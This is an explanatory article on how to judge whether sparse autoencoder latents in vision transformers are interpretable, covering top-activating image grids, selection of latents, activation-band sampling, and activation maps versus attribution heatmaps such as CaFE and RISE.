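# How to judge whether sparse autoencoder latents in vision models are interpretable

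## What is a latent in a vision model, and what would make it interpretable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, as a combination of a few active units out of many. Each unit is called a latent. Researchers first used SAEs this way on large language models, then applied them to vision models, where they look for latents that represent object parts, textures, styles or whole scenes. They often call such latents interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can understand what a latent represents. But people use the word for several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

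### How a vision transformer represents an image

Most of this work concerns vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described for image recognition. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The model flattens each patch's pixels into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 in the "Base" size). It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, and the result is a patch token. The model also places one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), in front of the patch tokens. This token belongs to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image.

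Each layer of the model then updates all 197 vectors. It applies self-attention, in which every token can draw on every other, and then a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the CLS token represents the whole image. Each patch token keeps its place on the grid, but by a late layer it may carry information from anywhere in the image because of self-attention.

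Researchers who train SAEs on vision transformers mostly use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, or DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron here is one coordinate of the model's internal vectors. Checking which images activate each neuron often fails to show what the model represents, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CLIP neuron that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

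The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed, using very small networks trained on synthetic data, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, e.g. five features in two dimensions. This is possible when the features are sparse, because rare features seldom occur together and the network loses little by giving them overlapping directions. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

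*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, and that SAEs and related methods can recover interpretable units even without it. An SAE that works well is therefore only weak evidence for superposition. Even if superposition does occur, a given SAE may not have found the right directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

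An SAE takes a vector x of length d from some layer of the model and tries to rebuild it. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The vector z has n entries, one per latent. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero. Every latent has two sets of weights. Its row in the encoder matrix determines which inputs make it fire. Its column in the decoder matrix, here written d_k, is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it does fire, so that

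$$\hat{x} = b_{pre} + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

The collection of these directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term adds up the activations of all latents to penalise the SAE for each one it uses, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gao and colleagues note that the penalty also pulls the remaining activations towards zero. They prefer the TopK rule, under which the encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. However, under TopK a latent may stay at zero on an image that contains the concept associated with it, merely because K other latents had larger values there.

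Several variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a rule that keeps the largest n × K values across a batch of n inputs, so an image of a crowded street can use more latents than an image of an empty sky. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the input using only its own latents. Researchers can combine this nesting with the other rules.

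The number of latents n is the dictionary size, and n divided by d is the expansion factor. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, used an expansion factor of 64 on a model with 768 dimensions, which gave 49,152 latents. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large dictionary could be dead, meaning they never fire. Two changes to the training reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

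### Patch latents, CLS latents and one value per image

The vector x can be a CLS token or a patch token, and the choice affects what we can learn from a latent. An SAE trained on CLS tokens, which Pach and colleagues mainly used, gives each latent one activation per image. The CLS token summarizes the image, but *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) describes it as entangling many visual attributes in one dense vector. The activation also has no position on the grid, so it doesn't show where in the image to look for its cause. An SAE trained on patch tokens gives each latent 196 activations per image, which form a rough map of where the latent fires. Lim and colleagues trained on all tokens for this reason. However, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the region where a latent fires can differ from the region that makes it fire.

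The two kinds of training also produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), an SAE trained on CLS tokens explained 99.3% of the variance in its inputs, compared with 94.8% for one trained on all tokens and 94.7% for one trained on patch tokens. But 68–86% of the latents in the study's CLS dictionaries were dead, compared with 37% in the all-token dictionary for the unpruned model. This may be partly because each image provides only one CLS token for training but nearly two hundred patch tokens.

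To rank images by a patch latent, researchers must pool its many activations in each image into one number, and their methods differ. Lim and colleagues take the mean over patches to choose the images that best represent a latent, and count the patches where its activation exceeds a small threshold to measure how widely it is active in an image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) take the maximum for their image-level scores. The choice of method can completely change the order of the images, as an invented case with 196 patches per image shows.

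| Where the latent fires | Maximum | Mean | Patches active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, at strength 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20 patches, at strength 6 | 6 | 0.61 | 20 |
| 98 patches, at strength 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 98 |

Each pooling rule ranks a different image first. Max-pooling favours small, intense details, while counting favours textures and backgrounds. A statement about a patch latent's "strongest images" is incomplete unless it names the pooling rule.

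### Four claims behind one word

When someone calls a latent interpretable, they may be making any of the following claims.

- Similarity: the images that activate the latent look alike.
- Naming: a person can say what those images share.
- Prediction: a person who knows the name or has seen the images can tell whether the latent will fire on a new image.
- Response: the latent changes when the concept changes, e.g. it falls when someone removes the object from the picture and leaves everything else alone.

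Similarity is the easiest of these to automate, and the MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues measures it. But similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good name. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP latent that fires on the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. These share almost no shapes or colours, yet "Brazil" is an easy name for the latent. Conversely, a latent might fire on grey, blurry, vaguely similar photographs, and any description people could find for them would also fit thousands of others.

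Stevens and colleagues also checked that their CLIP latent did not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. This was a small test of prediction, on pictures they had chosen themselves. They then searched an SAE trained on DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a latent that also fired on the Brazilian pictures. But in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the images that activated it most strongly showed lamps, so they concluded that the latent does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. The Brazilian pictures alone would have made "Brazil" seem a fair name for it.

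A name can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit in a language model that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" wrongly predicts that the unit fires at every other "stop" too, but it still scores well under a measure that mostly rewards covering the cases where the unit does fire. In SAEs, a known source of such errors is feature absorption, one of the failure modes listed by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because more specialized latents fire instead. A latent for dogs might stay at zero on terriers, and a person who had correctly understood the rest of its behaviour would still predict those images wrongly.

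An interpretation can predict a latent's activations well but fail to predict how the latent responds when an image is edited, because things in photographs occur together. Suppose that a latent fires on snow. In a collection where most snow scenes come from ski resorts, the interpretation "skis" will predict its activations quite well, and only an edited picture, with the skis removed and the snow still there, would expose the mistake. Klotz and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on CLIP's representations of bird photographs and matched the latents to attributes that people had annotated. The matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the tendency of the matched latents to respond correctly when an image editor changed the attribute peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

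Response here means the image's effect on the latent. Many papers instead test how the model's output changes when a researcher changes the latent by hand. For instance, when Pach and colleagues raised the activation of a "pencil" latent in a system that answers questions about images, the system's love poem became a text about pencils. This is good evidence about the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction, but it doesn't show which images make the latent fire. That depends on the latent's encoder weights, which the experiment bypasses by overriding the activation.

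### What reconstruction leaves open

The training loss does not test any of the four claims. It rewards an SAE for reconstructing vectors from few latents, and none of its terms refer to images, words or people. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with K = 1, which could reconstruct every input perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space. This dictionary would be as sparse as possible, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret.

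Less extreme cases occur in real models. After the third block of the transformer, the SAEs in *Sparse but Not Simpler* reconstruct the CLS token almost perfectly (99.98% of the variance), with 16 latents active on an average image. Only about 17 of the 24,576 latents (0.07%) are alive there, so nearly all of those 17 must fire on nearly every image. Knowing that one of them fires therefore gives almost no information about what the image contains.

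Pach and colleagues found that better reconstruction can come with less similarity among the images that activate a latent. Their SAE explained 31.3% of the variance when they allowed an average of one active latent per image and 74.9% when they allowed 50, but the latents' activating images were more alike overall in the first setting. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. All of them reconstructed well, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.89 and 0.99. Their average autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written explanation, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the SAE with the worst reconstruction had the second-best score. The language model worked from captions of image patches, which lose visual detail, and this may explain some of the low scores. Even so,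 a high R² did not indicate which SAEs would score well.

### An invented latent

We can use a made-up example to compare methods for testing these claims. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 240 that show zebras, and a latent fires on 500 of the 50,000, meaning that its pooled activation on each is above zero. The 16 images on which it fires most strongly all show zebras.

Most people would call this a zebra latent. The 16 images look alike and "zebra" names what they share, so there is support for similarity and naming at the top of the activation range. Nobody has yet tried to predict the latent's activation on a new photograph, or painted the stripes out of an old one to see whether the activation changes. Even if the latent fires on every zebra in the collection, at least 260 of the 500 images that activate it show no zebra.

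## What do the most strongly activating images show, and what do they hide?

Most claims that a latent is interpretable begin with a grid of the images that activate it most strongly. To make these grids, researchers run a collection of images through the vision model and the SAE and record each latent's activation on every image or patch. For each latent, they display the top images, typically 9 to 16, and look for something the images share. This requires no labels and no additional model, and a single pass through the collection gives a grid for every latent.

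An early public web explorer, from 2024, shows a grid of the 16 ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate each latent of an SAE trained on the CLS token of a CLIP model. One grid contains things from the era of the First World War, including a biplane and an ocean liner. Another contains pictures connected with Italy, including a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it". Such grids suggest that CLIP represents periods and countries as well as objects and textures.

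More recent studies use the same ranking and add to it. Stevens and colleagues let a user highlight patches of an image, such as the blue feathers on a jay's wing. Their software then finds the latents that are most active there and retrieves other images on which those latents fire strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants nine strongly activating images per latent, each with a heatmap. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the top 50 patches for each latent, along with the photographs they came from.

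In any published grid of images, a sorting rule has picked a few images to represent the latent, and a person or another rule has picked a few latents to represent the dictionary. The choice of images can mislead us about what a latent responds to, and the choice of latents can mislead us about how many are as clear as the one shown.

### Below the top sixteen

The hypothetical zebra latent from the previous section fires on 500 of 50,000 photographs, and the 16 that activate it most strongly all show zebras. Suppose we look at the other 484.

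| Rank by activation | Images | Zebras | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 17–116 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 117–500 | 384 | 96 | 25% |
| All activating images | 500 | 192 | 38% |

A random draw of 16 from the 500 would contain about six zebras and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being all zebras. The grid is all zebras because the images were sorted by activation, so we can't treat it as a sample of what the latent does.

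The name "zebra" has some value. Zebras make up only 0.48% of the collection, so even in the weakest activation band they are about 50 times as common as in the whole collection. The latent also fires on 192 of the 240 zebra photographs, or 80%. If we count it as "on" only for the top 116 images, 83% of those show zebras, but they include just 40% of the zebra photographs in the collection. So "zebra" describes the latent's strong activations fairly well, but it is a poor description of everything that makes the latent fire.

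The 38% is the relevant figure for someone who sees the latent fire on a new photograph and wants to know what that means. To measure what the latent contributes to the SAE's reconstruction, it is probably better to weight images by activation, since a latent adds its direction in proportion to how strongly it fires. Suppose the average activation is 10 in the top band, 5 in the middle and 1 at the bottom, and that zebras and other images activate the latent equally strongly within each band. Zebra photographs then account for 63% of the total activation.

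We also can't learn from the 16 images what the other 308 photographs show. If they show pedestrian crossings and striped shirts, a better name would be "black-and-white stripes", and the latent may well respond to a single concept. If they show bicycles and soup, the latent is polysemantic.

### Sampling across the activation range

Activation-band sampling is a direct way to find out. A researcher divides the activating images into bands, draws some at random from each band, and counts how many fit the proposed name, ideally without knowing which band an image came from. The estimated share over all activating images is

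$$\hat{p} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\hat{p}_b$$

where N_b is the number of images in band b, N is the total across bands, and p̂_b is the share of sampled images in that band that fit the name. For the zebra latent the true shares give 0.032 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.768 × 0.25 = 0.384.

It's easy to forget to weight each band by its share of the activating photographs. If the researcher draws 16 images from each band and pools them without weights, about 33 of the 48 will show zebras, and the latent will seem to be right two thirds of the time. The bottom band should get the most images, because it holds 77% of the activating photographs and a sample of 16 from it gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

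The bands can divide the images by rank or by activation strength. Bands with equal numbers of images show what a typical activation looks like. Bands of equal width in activation strength hold few images at the top and many at the bottom, and are better for finding the strength at which the latent's name stops fitting the images.

Sampling from the images that do not activate the latent is less useful for rare concepts. The zebra latent misses 48 zebras among the 49,500 photographs that do not activate it, so a random sample would contain about one zebra per thousand photographs. Searching the collection for zebras and checking whether the latent fires on them takes much less work.

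Few studies directly test how well the names of vision SAE latents fit images across activation bands, so it is unclear how typical the zebra numbers are. Chiaburu and colleagues generate an explanation from five top-activating images, then test it on five other top-activating images and five random ones. Including random images makes the test harder than using top images alone, but no images are deliberately drawn from the middle of the activation range.

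One of their worked examples shows some of what the middle can contain. The latent comes from an SAE trained on bird photographs, and each patch has a score from 0 to 10. A language model given captions of the patches labeled the latent as responding to green vegetation. A grassy patch scored 5 and a curled leaf scored 6, but a patch captioned as blue sky with white clouds also scored 6, and one captioned as a bird's wing scored 3. All of these patches came from the images used to write the explanation. The captions may be wrong, and a patch token can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so these scores don't disprove the label. But someone who saw only the photographs, without the patch scores, would have had no reason to doubt it.

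Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found in *From Activation to Intervention* that adding weakly activating images to the top ones for contrast helped a language model predict which of two new images a latent fires on more strongly.

### How the collection shapes the concept

A latent's top images can only come from the collection we search. If we ranked street photographs by the zebra latent's activation, the top 16 might all show pedestrian crossings, and we would give the latent a different name with equal confidence.

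In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues made this argument about BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. They ran a large set of sentences through the model and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221 on one dataset, these sentences strongly suggested song titles, or perhaps the particular grammar that titles have. When they ran 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron had nothing to do with songs. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised repeating such experiments on several datasets.

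This result is about ordinary neurons in a language model, which are often polysemantic. It gives us a reason to check vision latents on more than one collection of images, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would fail. A change of pattern also doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic. A latent for stripes, for example, could activate most strongly on zebras in one collection and on pedestrian crossings in another.

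For vision SAEs, the comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 by Stevens and colleagues comes closest to a test. The previous section described their DINOv2 latent that fired on Brazilian pictures but whose top ImageNet images were of lamps. They also found a CLIP latent that fires on car crashes, crashed planes and cartoon collisions, and looked for its closest counterpart in DINOv2. That counterpart did not fire reliably on all of the accident pictures, and its top ImageNet images showed that it did not represent crashes. In both cases, a second set of images overturned a name that a small hand-picked set had suggested. However, the researchers looked for these two latents in order to compare models. Nobody appears to have taken a random sample of vision latents, ranked two or more large image collections for each, and counted how often the name changes.

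Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are dogs, and they make up more than a tenth of the images. A latent for lolling tongues or wet fur would therefore probably have a grid of top images full of dogs. In the CLIP explorer, the grid for the Italian latent contains a surprising number of ambulances, and the grid for a Harry Potter latent contains several bridges. The explorer's creator attributed both to the limited range of subjects in ImageNet. A viewer who didn't suspect this might have named the Italian latent "emergency vehicles".

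Researchers often rank images from the same collection they used to train the SAE. The latents are then directions that help reconstruct those particular images, so the grid gives little evidence of how they behave on other images.

Even when a name fits every activating image, it may describe the wrong one of several things that occur together, as with the snow and the skis in the previous section. Gu and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for fine distinctions, such as those between bird species, because several properties occupy the same part of the picture. They describe pairs of latents that fire on nearly the same images, in nearly the same places, but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Band sampling doesn't help, because the properties occur together in every band. A more varied collection of images helps only if some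 of them have one property without the other.

### Which latents stand for the dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents and people can name only 1% of them. That still leaves 100 latents with convincing image grids, far more than a paper has room to show. A paper can therefore fill a page with convincing examples even if people can't interpret almost any of the dictionary's latents.

This worry is realistic, because the CLIP explorer's creator reported that the vast majority of its latents fell into a cluster that fired rarely and without regard to what the images showed. The grids for Italy and the First World War come from the remaining minority. The explorer also included a game in which the user sees only which latents are active on a hidden image and has to guess the image. Since the hidden image determines which latents appear, nobody can leave out the ones that are hard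 to interpret.

Recent studies have used quite different rules to choose the latents they examine. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, looks for the latents with the highest concept coverage, meaning those whose top images most often repeat particular concepts.

| Rule | Study | Latents examined | What the rule lets us conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | *Beyond Interpretability* | Those whose top images share the most concepts | Some latents have consistent top images |
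| Highest mean activation | Chiaburu and colleagues | 200 of 12,288 per dictionary | How the most active latents behave |
| Importance to the classifier | Colin and colleagues | 500–1,300 per model, from 3,840 or 7,680 | How latents that drive predictions behave |
| Random after filtering | Gu and colleagues | 1,000 of 16,384 per dictionary | The average among latents that pass the filters |
| By hand | Sharma | 8 of 8,192 | Some latents look clear, and how those eight behave |
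| By hand, starting from an image | Stevens and colleagues | Individual latents from 24,576 | Some latents fit the chosen concept |

Choosing latents by highest score can show that a kind of latent exists, but not how common it is. The same goes for the highest MonoSemanticity scores in a dictionary. If researchers use the same images for scoring and display, they will also select some latents whose top images are consistent partly by luck, because there are thousands to choose from. They can avoid this by scoring latents on one half of the collection and displaying images from the other half.

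Which latents have the "highest mean activation" depends on what the mean is taken over. Chiaburu and colleagues first removed latents that fired on too few patches, then averaged each remaining latent's activation over all images and kept the top 200. This favours latents that fire often. With the activations assumed above, the zebra latent averages about 0.02 over the 50,000 photographs, while a latent that fires at strength 1 on half of them averages 0.5. The average autointerpretability scores Chiaburu and colleagues report for their dictionaries therefore describe 1.6% of the latents, and probably the more common ones. Sharma also ranked latents by mean activation, but took the mean over each latent's top 50 patches, so a rare latent with a few very strong activations could rank highly.

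Colin and colleagues picked an image from each of 559 broad categories and took the three latents that mattered most to the model's prediction for that image, leaving out latents that fired on more than 10% of patches. This rule is sensible for explaining a classifier's decisions, but it excludes latents that rarely influence a prediction, which may be most of the dictionary.

Random sampling is the only rule in the table that supports an estimate for a whole population of latents. With a sample of 1,000, the standard error of a simple proportion is at most 1.6 percentage points. But the estimate covers only latents that pass the filters. Gu and colleagues removed dead and dense latents, then those with more than 20% of their activation on the background. They also required each latent to have five usable pairs of test images that were similar overall but activated it very differently. This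 excludes latents that never produce such a contrast, which may be among the hardest to interpret.

Because of the filters, two studies of SAE latents on the same dataset may measure quite different kinds of latent. Gu and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues both used CUB, a standard set of bird photographs. For their user study, Chiaburu and colleagues chose two of the most active latents, one for tree branches and one for water. These are background in a bird photograph, and the filter Gu and colleagues applied would probably have removed both.

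### Eight latents from an aircraft classifier

Sharma's study shows how the two selections combine. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy on test images. The network's final stage represents each photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these vectors, and it explained 99.8% of the variance on the test set.

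The test set had about 1,000 photographs, or roughly 49,000 patches, so the top 50 patches for a latent were about 0.1% of them. Sharma ranked the latents by their average activation over those 50 patches, saved the top 100 for inspection, and picked eight that were visually interpretable and covered a range of aircraft parts. The eight included latents for landing gear, cockpit regions, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

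Sharma reports that even these eight latents each fired on more than one aircraft part across the 50 patches. The latent for flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism) also fired on various parts of the fuselage, and a landing gear latent also fired near the engines. This is a good reason to look at 50 examples instead of nine, since a secondary pattern that appears in a tenth of the patches could easily be missing from a set of nine.

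For three of the eight latents, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family. One of these latents is described as "rear landing gear", but every example is from a Boeing 737. It might respond to landing gear on 737s or to something else about that part of the plane, and we can't tell which from the top 50 patches. The test set has about 14 photographs per family on average, so some of the patches could be neighbours in the same photograph, which would leave fewer than 50 independent examples.

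Sharma then tested the latents by blurring parts of the photographs. Blurring the 3 by 3 block of patches around where a latent fired reduced its activation by 1.58 on average, compared with 0.29 for a random block elsewhere in the image. The classifier changed its answer in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the random blocks. Blurring only the patch where the latent fired had much smaller effects, reducing activation by 0.31 on average. So the latents depend on the area around where they fire, and the classifier uses information from that area. However, blurring a block removes the landing gear along with everything around it, so the latent's name remains as uncertain as before. Some of the random blocks may also have been mostly sky, which would exaggerate the difference.

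When Sharma instead set a latent to zero across the whole grid, the classifier never changed its answer. The raw score for the correct aircraft family fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 4.50 when Sharma blurred the larger block. The classifier depends much more on the region than on the individual latent, at least when that latent is removed by itself.

All these experiments used only the top 50 patches for each of the eight latents, so they can't show whether the names still fit at weaker activations. Sharma also notes that the eight latents may not be representative of the dictionary. Repeating the same blurring on patches from the middle of the activation range, and on randomly chosen latents, would have addressed both problems.

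### The case for starting at the top

It still makes sense to look at top-activating images first, because if a latent represents a concept, the concept should be easiest to see where the activation is strongest. Weak activations are harder to interpret. A researcher who began with the weakest 384 images for the zebra latent might never have thought of zebras. Some weak activations may also be side effects of the method. Under superposition, for instance, a latent may activate weakly on an image because of a different concept whose direction overlaps with its own.

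Top images also help identify latents that are hard to interpret. If nobody can find anything in common among the 16 strongest images, a random sample from the rest is unlikely to reveal a pattern. However, the viewer may lack the knowledge to see one. The Brazilian pictures that Stevens and colleagues found have little in common for someone who doesn't recognise Copacabana's pavement.

The grids are most useful as a quick source of hypotheses, which is how Stevens and colleagues use them. In their blue jay example, the retrieved images suggested that a CLIP latent represents blue feathers. When they lowered that latent's activation, the predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Like the "pencil" experiment in the previous section, this doesn't test what makes the latent activate. But unlike a grid chosen because it looked convincing,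 the experiment could have failed to support the hypothesis. Stevens and colleagues also acknowledge that finding latents worth manipulating still takes manual exploration, so the examples they tested were also selected.

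## Does a heatmap show what makes a latent fire?

Researchers often put a heatmap beside each top-activating image to show where in the image the latent fires. The heatmap for the zebra latent can cover the zebra even when the activation depends on other parts of the image. To find out what made the latent fire, researchers need a different kind of heatmap, one that shows which parts of the image the activation depends on.

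The first kind, an activation map, shows a latent's activation on each of an image's patch tokens, of which there are typically 196. Software arranges these values on the patch grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually smoothing between cells, and overlays it in colour. The smoothing makes the map look more detailed than it is. If the software also rescales the colours for each image, a weak activation can look as bright as a strong one.

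Many studies treat the brightest patch as the evidence for what a latent represents. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to image-generating transformers, crops each image around the position of the token where a latent is most active. The crop is informative only if it contains what caused the activation.

### How evidence moves between patches

Self-attention can separate the two locations. In simplified form, with one attention head and no normalization, an attention step changes the token at patch i to

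$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$$

The weights a_ij add up to 1 and determine how much patch i takes from each patch j, and W is a learned matrix. If w_k is latent k's row in the encoder matrix, the latent's input at patch i, leaving out the bias terms, is

$$w_k \cdot x_i' = w_k \cdot x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,(w_k \cdot W x_j)$$

The first term comes from the patch itself and the rest can come from anywhere in the image. A latent can therefore fire on a patch of bare floor because of an object on the other side of the room. This mixing happens at every layer, and a large vision transformer has 24.

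### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer of a large CLIP model and looked for the image regions behind each activation. They define a latent's effective receptive field on an image as a set of scores, one per patch, for how much each patch contributed to the activation. Their procedure, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), can use any of several attribution methods to compute the scores:

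- Gradients measure how much the activation would change if a patch's pixels changed slightly.
- Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- KernelSHAP hides many combinations of patches and estimates each patch's average contribution across them.
- AttnLRP starts from the activation and works backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer, dividing the activation among the inputs at each step.

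In one of their images, a latent they call "Despair" fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, while the effective receptive field highlights some spilled pills. They report that this latent fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. They describe another latent, which might look like an open-mouth detector, as representing a "roaring face" because it fires only if eyes and a nose are also present.

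Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents at each layer by hand to find out how common such mismatches are. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were latents that fire only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22, so for most latents the activation map highlighted roughly the right place. These were subjective judgments about one model. The SAEs were also Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first latents normally belong to the smallest nested dictionary and tend to represent more general concepts, so the first 100 may not be typical of the rest.

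### The patch-insertion test

Han and colleagues checked their heatmaps by starting with a blank image and adding patches from the original, beginning with the highest-scoring. If the scores identify what causes the latent to fire, its activation should recover after only a few patches. The area under the curve of activation against the number of patches inserted summarizes how quickly it recovers.

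Suppose a simplified version of the "Despair" image has four regions: a face, some pills, a floor and a wall. Whenever the face and the pills are both visible, the latent reaches its full activation of 8, on the floor token. Otherwise it stays at zero. On the full image, its activations are 8 on the floor, 2 on the wall, 1 on the face and 0 on the pills. If we insert the regions from highest activation to lowest, the latent stays at zero until the fourth step, so its average activation over the four steps is 25% of the full value. If we insert the face and the pills first, it reaches full activation at the second step, and the average is 75%.

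In the real test, patches ranked by attribution restored the latent's activation faster than patches ranked by activation across the layers, and AttnLRP did best. Even latents that fire in the expected place showed a modest improvement. Han and colleagues plot these scores but don't give the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The test shows that the highest-scoring patches are enough to make the latent fire on an otherwise blank image, but not that the latent needs them in the original, where other patches might have the same effect. The same three researchers are more careful in a later paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), where they replace "causal" with "attributional" when describing the evidence and call the insertion test a proxy.

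### Masking the image at random

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs no access to the model's internal calculations. It generates many random masks, each hiding some parts of the image and leaving others visible. To make a mask, it switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount. For each masked image, the researcher records the latent's activation, pooled over patches or taken at one chosen token. The score of a location p is

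$$S(p) = \frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(p)\, z_k(I \odot M_i)$$

Here N is the number of masks, M_i(p) is 1 if mask i leaves location p visible and 0 otherwise, q is the chance that a location is visible, and z_k(I ⊙ M_i) is the latent's activation on the masked image. The score is roughly the average activation over the masks that leave p visible.

We can calculate these scores for the four-region image if each region is visible half the time. We assume the floor token can still fire when the floor is hidden, because a hidden patch still has a token that receives information from other patches. The last column is for a different latent that fires at strength 8 if either the face or the pills are visible.

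| Region | Activation map | RISE, both needed | RISE, either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowning face | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Spilled pills | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Floor | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 6 |

RISE correctly highlights the face and the pills, while the activation map highlights the floor. But RISE gives regions with no influence a score of 2 or 6 instead of zero, because they are often visible when the latent fires for other reasons. One latent needs both pills and a frowning face, and the other needs either one. Once software rescales each map to run from its lowest value to its highest, their RISE maps are identical, so we can't tell the latents apart from the heatmap.

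Exact Shapley values, which KernelSHAP approximates, have the same problem and give the face and the pills 4 each in both cases. A researcher could tell the latents apart by covering only the pills, which would drop the first latent to zero and leave the second at 8. Han and colleagues don't report such a test for "Despair" or the "roaring face", so the claim that these latents need a combination of things has less support than the claim about where in the image the evidence is.

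Masking can also mislead because the model may respond to the black or grey area itself. Few photographs are half blacked out, so a latent might stop firing because the picture looks strange, or it might respond to the edges of the mask. The mask's resolution also limits what the heatmap can show. If one cell usually covers both the eyes and the nose, the map can't show which of them matters. If a latent responds to motion blur, masking half of a blurred photograph leaves the other half blurred, so every location may get a similar score even though the latent depends entirely on the image.

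Colin and colleagues, who used RISE maps to score where people clicked, compared them with maps from HSIC, another method that perturbs the image. The HSIC peaks fell in high-scoring parts of the RISE maps, with median scores of 0.89 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the maps don't depend much on the details of RISE, although any distortion from perturbing images may affect both methods. RISE maps show which regions affect a latent's activation, although Colin and colleagues describe the ones they showed participants as indicating where the latent fires. For a latent like "Despair", the regions that affect the activation would differ from those where the latent fires.

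### A rabbit and everything around it

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of map on real photographs. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and looked for the latents that mattered most in classifying images into ImageNet categories. For many categories, the top few included what they call an "Elsewhere" latent.

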